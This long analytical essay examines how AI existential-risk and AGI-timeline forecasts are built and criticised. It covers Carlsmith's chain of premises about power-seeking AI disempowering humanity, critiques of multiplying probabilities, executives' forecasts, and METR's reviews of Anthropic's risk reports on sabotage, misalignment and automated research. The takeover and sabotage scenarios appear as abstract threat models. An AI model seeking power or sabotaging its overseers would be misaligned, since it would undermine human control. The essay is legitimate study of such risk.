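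The table shows eight of these sets of answers beside Carlsmith's, with the premises numbered as above. The last column gives each person's stated overall probability, which did not have to equal the product of their answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
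| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
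| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate of the danger is five times the superforecasters', but the six columns show that they disagree mainly about the last three premises. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three, whose probabilities multiply to 42 percent for them and 21 percent for him. The last three multiply to 0.5 percent for them and 25 percent for him. The superforecasters mostly expected people to contain AI failures, and they also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers whether it would be a catastrophe largely an ethical question, which gives him less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

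Dividing the argument into premises showed where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed but did little to resolve the disagreement. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023), he reported that the review had changed his views only somewhat. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

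Publishing the numbers also let a reader notice a conversion error, though the reader's correction was wrong too. In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith converted 0.00002 percent, which is one in five million, to one in five hundred thousand. A reader told him it was one in fifty million, and he thanked the reader and edited the text.

### Does a longer chain give a lower answer?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, put the probability of catastrophe at 77 percent or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objected to several of Carlsmith's probabilities and to the method. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Six such steps multiply to 1.6 percent and three multiply to 12.5 percent, whatever the argument is about. Soares worried that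 Carlsmith's 5 percent, which lies between the two, mostly reflected this "multi-stage fallacy".

He then tried it on his own estimates. His three-step version used probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he quickly filled in all six premises, he got 69 percent, so doubling the number of steps lowered the result by eight percentage points.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a three-step version in an appendix. Its values were 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, almost the same as his six-step answer. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the six-step answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

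He also replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities. He thought the skill lies in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties, and that "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "we fail" were plainly separate. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound, but he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the total risk.

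Soares's best suggestion was to write the opposite argument in the same form. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith correctly replied that people might survive without all three, but the same objection applies to his own chain of premises. Lifland made a related criticism in his review. He thought people underestimate the risk when they ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where the danger is over.

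The gap between the products and the overall probabilities in the table gives Soares some support. Kokotajlo's overall probability is 1.5 times his product, and the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Part of the superforecasters' gap may be a statistical artefact, since multiplying the median answers to six questions doesn't generally give the median of the forecasters' individual products.

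### Correlated steps

A chain of this kind gives the right answer only if each probability fully accounts for the earlier steps, which people find hard to do. For example, Carlsmith gives his third and fifth premises 40 percent each. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both being true would be 16 percent.

Now suppose both depend on how competently the world handles AI, and that competence and incompetence are equally likely. In a competent world each premise has a 10 percent chance of being true, and in an incompetent world each has a 70 percent chance. Each is still 40 percent likely overall. But the chance that both are true is 1 percent in the competent world and 49 percent in the incompetent one, which averages 25 percent. If the third premise is true, the world is probably incompetent, and the right probability for the fifth is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5 percent.

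The correlation could also be negative. If obvious difficulties with alignment frighten governments into acting, the fifth premise might be only 10 percent likely where the third is 70 percent likely, and more likely where the third is less likely.

| Relation between premises 3 and 5 | Chance that both are true | Carlsmith's total, other values unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 16% | 5.1% |
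| Both more likely in an incompetent world | 25% | 8.0% |
| One more likely when the other is less likely | 7% | 2.2% |

Carlsmith defined his 40 percent for the fifth premise as conditional on the earlier ones, so the second row shows an error in his estimate only if he adjusted too little for them. Nobody can tell from the number whether he adjusted enough. He agreed with Soares that hidden common causes deserved more attention and suggested a fast takeoff and general incompetence as candidates.

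### One survey, five answers

Carlsmith gave each premise a single value and discussed the uncertainty around it only in a footnote. When he entered low and high values for the premises, his overall risk estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

In 2022 Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, tried to treat this uncertainty properly in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums for their probabilities on a slightly different chain of steps, which takes the invention of artificial general intelligence for granted. A program then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, it picked a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Toby Ord and two colleagues had used the same method in 2018 to explain why humans see no sign of aliens.

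The results were lopsided because one low probability reduces a product by more than a high one can offset. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent leaves the product unchanged. About half of the artificial forecasts came out below 3 percent. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, and the essay concluded that most experts had overestimated the risk almost tenfold.

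Commenters found two main faults. The first was that the program mixed answers from different people. If one respondent gives each of the six steps 10 percent and another gives each 99 percent, their own totals are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6 percent, because only one forecast in 64 uses the second respondent's answer at every step. Mixing therefore hides the possibility that one of them is right about every step.

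The other fault was that Bates summarised the 5,000 forecasts in the headline figure with a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary average does. One commenter illustrated the problem with a bet on two coins. One coin is fair, the other lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and the player wins if both land heads. The player's chance is either 1 or 49 percent. If the two are equally likely, a sensible bettor treats the chance as 25 percent, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent.

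Bates answered these points with new calculations from the survey, and together they show how much each choice mattered.

| Calculation from the same survey | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Typical answer to each question, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own product, ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Mixed forecasts, ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
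| Mixed forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing the respondents cuts the ordinary average by nearly half, while changing the type of average cuts it by a factor of six or more. Most of the striking result therefore came from the choice of average, which has little to do with AI. When another reader asked what would happen if the highest and lowest tenths of the answers were removed, Bates reran the program and got about 7 percent. He called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

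Bates argued that the spread of forecasts mattered more than any average. If half of all possible worlds are nearly safe, funders should try to find out whether ours is one of them. But the spread shows how much the respondents disagree, not how much possible worlds differ. If all 42 respondents had answered 50 percent to every question, the program would have shown no spread, however unsure each of them was.

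The reanalysis was wrong but unusually useful. It was possible because Carlsmith had published the structure of his estimate. Bates provided a downloadable spreadsheet and replied quickly to questions, so strangers could work out within one comment thread where the 1.6 percent had come from.

### Percentages without a chain

Most of the well-known estimates were given without such a model. Ord's is the most careful of these. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten. He started from what he took to be the experts' view, that there was a one in two chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the century, and added that such AI might well take over humanity's future. The two figures imply a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if that AI arrives. A critic can dispute either figure, but Ord doesn't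 break the 20 percent down further.

The later figures come mainly from interviews and talks.

| Person | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | July 2025 | About 50% | Things don't go well, if humanity remains reckless |
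| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Joseph Carlsmith, joining Anthropic | November 2025 | "Double-digit" | AI destroys humanity's entire future |

These people are estimating different things. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a war or a dictatorship, and Karnofsky's figure depends on a condition that may not hold. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's work, warned that forecasters can lower their estimate of a risk by defining it narrowly, and that some people are more optimistic than others about everything.

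Critics of an estimate given without a model can do little more than call the number too high or too low, ask what it covers, or point to the speaker's interests. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, less than a thousandth of Hinton's figure. Readers can't tell from the two numbers whether the men disagree about how capable AI will become, how hard it is to control, or how people will respond. Finding the source of such a disagreement takes separate work. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and others at 0.12 percent. The participants had to work together to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

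The figures have changed. Hinton had earlier said 10 percent, and in 2023 Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. But these changes were restatements, and no critic appears to have found a mistake and got it corrected, since the figures come with no working to check. It isn't clear that Amodei became more worried, because his later figure of 25 percent was already the top of his 2023 range and was for a different event.

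Carlsmith's current estimate is also given without a model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he gives no chain of premises and no date by which the catastrophe would happen, so readers can't tell from the figure which premises he has changed since 2021. By contrast, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revises a forecast based on eleven named claims and attributes part of the increase to new probabilities for some of them.

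### When a bare number is more candid

There is a reasonable case for giving only the overall figure. A chain is misleading if its author chose the inputs to fit an existing intuition, as a critic of the biological anchors forecast suspected. Kokotajlo evidently didn't believe the result of multiplying his own probabilities, and 65 percent more honestly represents his view. The eleven-claim forecast is a larger example of the same problem. In its first version, the claims gave about 37.5 percent, but adjustments for bias and omitted factors reduced this about elevenfold, to 3.38 percent, so the adjustments mattered at least as much as the chain.

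A chain can also suggest that its author knows which steps lead to disaster. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses the limits of such "linear" models and distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Risk usually means that the possible outcomes and their chances are known, as in roulette. Someone predicting the effects of a new kind of mind faces uncertainty, because they may not be able to list the outcomes. Carlsmith himself wrote that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussed.

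Someone who gives a bare 25 percent claims to know as much as someone who derives 25 percent from six factors, but hides whatever steps they have in mind. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that forecasting a conclusion directly can conceal how many things must happen first. A forecaster who distrusts the product of the factors can still publish it alongside their overall judgement and explain the difference, as Lifland did with his timelines. Readers then know which number the forecaster believes and can still dispute the individual steps.

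## Timelines stated in prose: Aschenbrenner's essay and company leaders' forecasts

Some of the best-known timelines are supported by an argument or simply quoted, without a model. The most detailed is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a 165-page essay read in Washington as well as in the AI industry. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. He called AGI, meaning a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

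### Counting orders of magnitude

The forecast is in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and compares the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it, up to the end of 2027. He doesn't write an equation, but his argument amounts to

G = (c + a) × t + u

where G is the total gain over GPT-4, c is the yearly growth in training compute, a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years. The last term, u, stands for what he calls "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using tools or working as an agent. AGI arrives when G reaches some threshold K.

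| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Basis for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | Expected spending on data centres |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 | Past trend, extended |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | Sum |
| Unhobbling | No number | No number | Judgement |

Aschenbrenner takes c from Epoch AI's estimates, which put it at about 0.5 a year, or slightly more than a threefold increase. For a, he cites a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2021 and a similar study of language models, both of which give about 0.5. He warns that the language-model figure has wide error bars and omits recent gains, because the leading companies no longer publish theirs. At these combined rates, effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth that Alexander later reported.

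Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is harder to derive. Two trends of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year add up to four over four years, a tenth of the 100,000-fold increase he predicts. Using the middle of his range for compute raises the total to 4.5. Reaching five in four years requires the top of that range, which he calls plausible, whereas he calls the bottom very likely. Counting from 2022, when OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training run, would also give five. The difference matters because he predicts a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and four is below his range for the first jump. At one order of magnitude a year, the fifth would arrive at the end of 2028.

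### What a reader would have to invent

Aschenbrenner gives many examples of unhobbling but no total. Step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics problems, and an Epoch AI survey found 5- to 30-fold gains from techniques such as tool use. He also makes one rough conversion based on the board game Hex, in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play can replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, letting them think for months instead of minutes would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training. He says it is hard to put such gains on the same scale as the other two inputs, and he leaves them out of the sum.

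He gives no value for K either. Instead, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, roughly, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. To get a date, a reader has to make up values for both K and u. If K is five and u is zero, AGI arrives at the end of 2028. If K is ten, it arrives at the end of 2033, or later, since he expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s. Setting u to two makes either date two years earlier.

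The reader would also need a distribution to replace "strikingly plausible" and a probability that companies run out of training data, which Aschenbrenner discusses at length and admits could stall progress. He does say that the most likely year for AGI should fall later this decade. That is a big change from his review of Carlsmith's report, in which he gave a 25 percent chance that developers could affordably build AI of roughly this kind by 2070. He explains that he used to spread his uncertainty over years and now spreads it over orders of magnitude, of which he expects about ten this decade. The reason is clear, but readers can't enter it into the old estimate to check whether it accounts for the change.

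Critics have questioned the chart that puts GPT-2, GPT-4 and an automated AI researcher on one continuous scale. The comparison with school students is its weakest part, because a smart high-school student can work on a project for a week, which GPT-4 could not. Aschenbrenner would answer that GPT-4 had the raw intelligence but was hobbled. In that case, the step from student to colleague depends largely on removing those limits, the one input he doesn't quantify. His other assumption open to challenge was that companies would find ways around the shortage of data. Progress hasn't stalled so far, and models have since gained the long reasoning and computer use he expected.

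None of this seems to have led to a correction. The online chapter still gives about five orders of magnitude and lists no changes. Even the arithmetic is hard to call an error, because his ranges include both four and five.

### What company leaders have forecast

The heads of the three leading AI companies give less reasoning than Aschenbrenner, though some of their dates have already passed.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
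|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Disputed |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed on a strict reading |
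| Altman | June 2025 | AI produces novel insights | 2026 | Met |
| Altman | October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman | October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about code has had the most scrutiny. Seven months after he made it, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it had not come true, even on the charitable reading that it was about Anthropic alone. *2025 in AI predictions* marks it false "in the relevant sense", though a commenter there disputes what Amodei meant. The blog Daring Fireball revisited the forecast in *Claim Chowder* (March 2026), expecting it to look laughable, but found Amodei wrong mainly because he had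 oversimplified.

The share of code written by AI was a poor milestone. In late 2025 AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but they reported that it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

Anthropic's official forecast is more ambitious. Powerful AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on its own on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares Anthropic's wordings. In a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The White House submission described in that post says only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", based on current research trajectories. Amodei had written in an essay cited in the post that they could come as early as 2026 or take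 much longer. A scorer therefore can't tell whether Anthropic meant a probability of 80 percent or 25 percent.

Redwood Research assumed a probability of about 50 percent and put its own at 6 percent. Anthropic had published only one intermediate prediction, about code, so Redwood derived others by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario to 60 percent of its length, which made powerful AI arrive in March 2027. In this timeline, Anthropic's research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September, and AI would fully automate their work by December. Redwood's own median forecast for the end of 2026 was that they would work 1.75 times as fast.

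The evidence since then is mixed. Redwood estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only 70 percent. The AI Futures Project's disputed estimate of the speed-up for November is also 70 percent, so by Redwood's conversion Anthropic is at least keeping up with the invented path. OpenAI's figures suggest much slower progress. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, whereas on the invented path AI would have been completing most two-week engineering tasks by June. The two companies may simply differ. Redwood suggested waiting until July 2027 before declaring Anthropic's forecast false.

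Those OpenAI figures also bear on Altman's forecast of a research intern. He called it "plausible" in October 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dates as internal goals that might be quite wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks can still finish an occasional three-day one, so the announcement is compatible with the 46 percent figure.

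Altman's June 2025 forecast of novel insights also did well. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* described that standard as inherently subjective, but AI then solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, which meets any reasonable version of it.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), tracks how his forecast changed during the year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he predicted three to five years, and in October two to three. Between June and October, the early end of his window moved from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the late end from mid-2031 to late 2029.

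Hassabis moved the late end of his window by 20 months, and 澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one basis for the change. Isomorphic says its system is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor on the hardest cases of molecules binding to proteins. That is impressive, but a specialised tool is weak evidence about every human cognitive ability. When Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward in April, readers could see which doubling time he had cut and by how much, but there is no comparable number to look up for Hassabis's change.

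### How the leaders compare with everyone else

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

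Some forecasts erred in the other direction and were far too slow. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, over nine months, both groups on its panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

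AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent forecasters much more harshly. By September it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Amodei's on code and Altman's on agents. It applies deadlines strictly, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, while on Todd's measure it is nearly right. Five forecasts is also a tiny sample, and one of the misses is Hinton's old forecast about radiologists.

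Todd's results rely heavily on benchmarks and revenue, which may make optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, benchmark scores implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed on real research work, and 41 times as long as Google's agents managed. If Naam is right, benchmark results could keep matching company leaders' forecasts even if AGI arrives later than they predict.

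The published forecasts also did reasonably well. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

### Right or wrong for unknown reasons

Todd could explain his misses because he had written down what he was extrapolating. He had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also didn't appreciate that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20. He corrected both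 mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Cotra could do the same for her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon. She started from the best model's five hours, assumed slightly less than two doublings a year to get just under 20 hours by December, and added a little in case the recent trend was faster. When a 12-hour model appeared within weeks, she knew to doubt the doubling rate she had assumed.

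Nobody can do this for the leaders, which makes even Todd's rule hard to apply. Anthropic made its forecast about two years before March 2027. If the leaders' forecasts take up to three times as long as stated, as when six months became 18, powerful AI could arrive as late as March 2031. If the delay is at most a year however long the forecast, the latest date is March 2028. A delay that grows with the length of the forecast would suggest that the doubling time is too short, while a delay of at most a year would suggest that the threshold is too low. We can't choose between the two for Anthropic without knowing which mistake Amodei tends to make, and he has published neither a doubling time nor a threshold.

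The leaders may well deserve some trust without a model, because they see unreleased systems and internal data that outside forecasters lack. But they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. A long record of dated forecasts would help outsiders judge how much the access and the incentive each matter, while a single large forecast would leave much unresolved. Redwood puts the chance of powerful AI arriving on time at 50 percent on Anthropic's view and 6 percent on its own. With those figures, an on-time arrival would favour Anthropic's view by about eight to one, but a failure to arrive on time would favour Redwood's by less than two to one.

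## Company risk reports and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic explains its view of present risks at far greater length than its forecast of powerful AI. It plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing whether its models, including any that only its own staff use, could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February edition, is more than 100 pages long and covers sabotage by AI, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rates each risk in words, such as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and "very low" for automated research.

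Automated research is a risk because AI that did most of the work in a technical field could speed that field up enormously. This could upset the balance of power between countries if people controlled the AI, or the AI could cause a catastrophe if it had dangerous goals. Anthropic concentrates on AI research, the field it knows best, and treats automation there as an early sign of automation elsewhere.

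Anthropic redacted one appendix of the report completely, and the section on automated research depends on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. To make up for this, Anthropic lets outside evaluators read more than the public can, and the public gets their opinion along with the redacted report. For an earlier pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

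### A survey of 16 employees

The February report was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met this threshold.

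METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey was weak evidence. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 1 percent or 49 percent, though only the 1 percent estimate would fit a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write in a number.

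Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up was very unlikely to raise the total. The survey's wording also favored lower answers, since one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

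One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

METR also found a gap in the argument that the danger was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results could speed up AI progress dramatically, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

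METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

On 27 April 2026 METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original judged the report as it stood. The updated version allowed for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make: disclosing the missing answer and stating that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in tools. These corrections removed one significant objection and one minor one. The objections to the survey's design and to the argument remained, because rewording the report could not resolve them.

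### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next report came out in August and covered its models up to 15 July. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

This time Anthropic gave the misalignment rating an explicit structure, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out. For each kind of misalignment,

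risk = P × H × U

where P is the chance that it exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds up the results for misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The formula resembles Carlsmith's chain of premises, but Anthropic fills it with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The total came to "very low", and Anthropic raised it to "low" because it had become less certain. Someone who disagrees about P can't work out how much the answer should change. Mowshowitz accepted the formula as true by definition but did not see how anyone could measure its terms.

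On automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up the company's work but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident about this as its most concrete tests saturated.

The twofold figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at that level. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

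METR read both versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public and private wording, and the table shows both beside later statements about the same question.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Wording or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | Just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but above 2 "seems plausible" |
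| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Filing for Anthropic's share sale | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | July's models had plausibly crossed it |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3. Also, if the estimate were normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2, there would be a 44 percent chance that the true figure exceeded 2.

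The public sentence is still defensible because it describes how much AI speeds up research, while the threshold concerns the pace of progress from all causes. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold even though AI alone has sped up progress only 1.8-fold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

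### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day as that review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic offered more access than METR had expected, though it could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records of their performance.

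The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth rate of scores since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Using the date when most employees gained access to a model let METR include models that Anthropic never released. The last column below converts each ratio into the number of months of progress at the earlier rate that would fit into one year.

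| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 months |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 months |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 | 20 months |

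The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the tests. Building an index from many tests requires an assumption about how far apart easy and hard tasks lie on the scale. If the hard tasks are further apart than assumed, recent models have improved more than their scores indicate. Different assumptions about this spacing gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

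METR gave two possible explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Because the index measures general skills, it can also understate how much a model speeds up research. According to Mowshowitz, an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not tried to improve its general skills.

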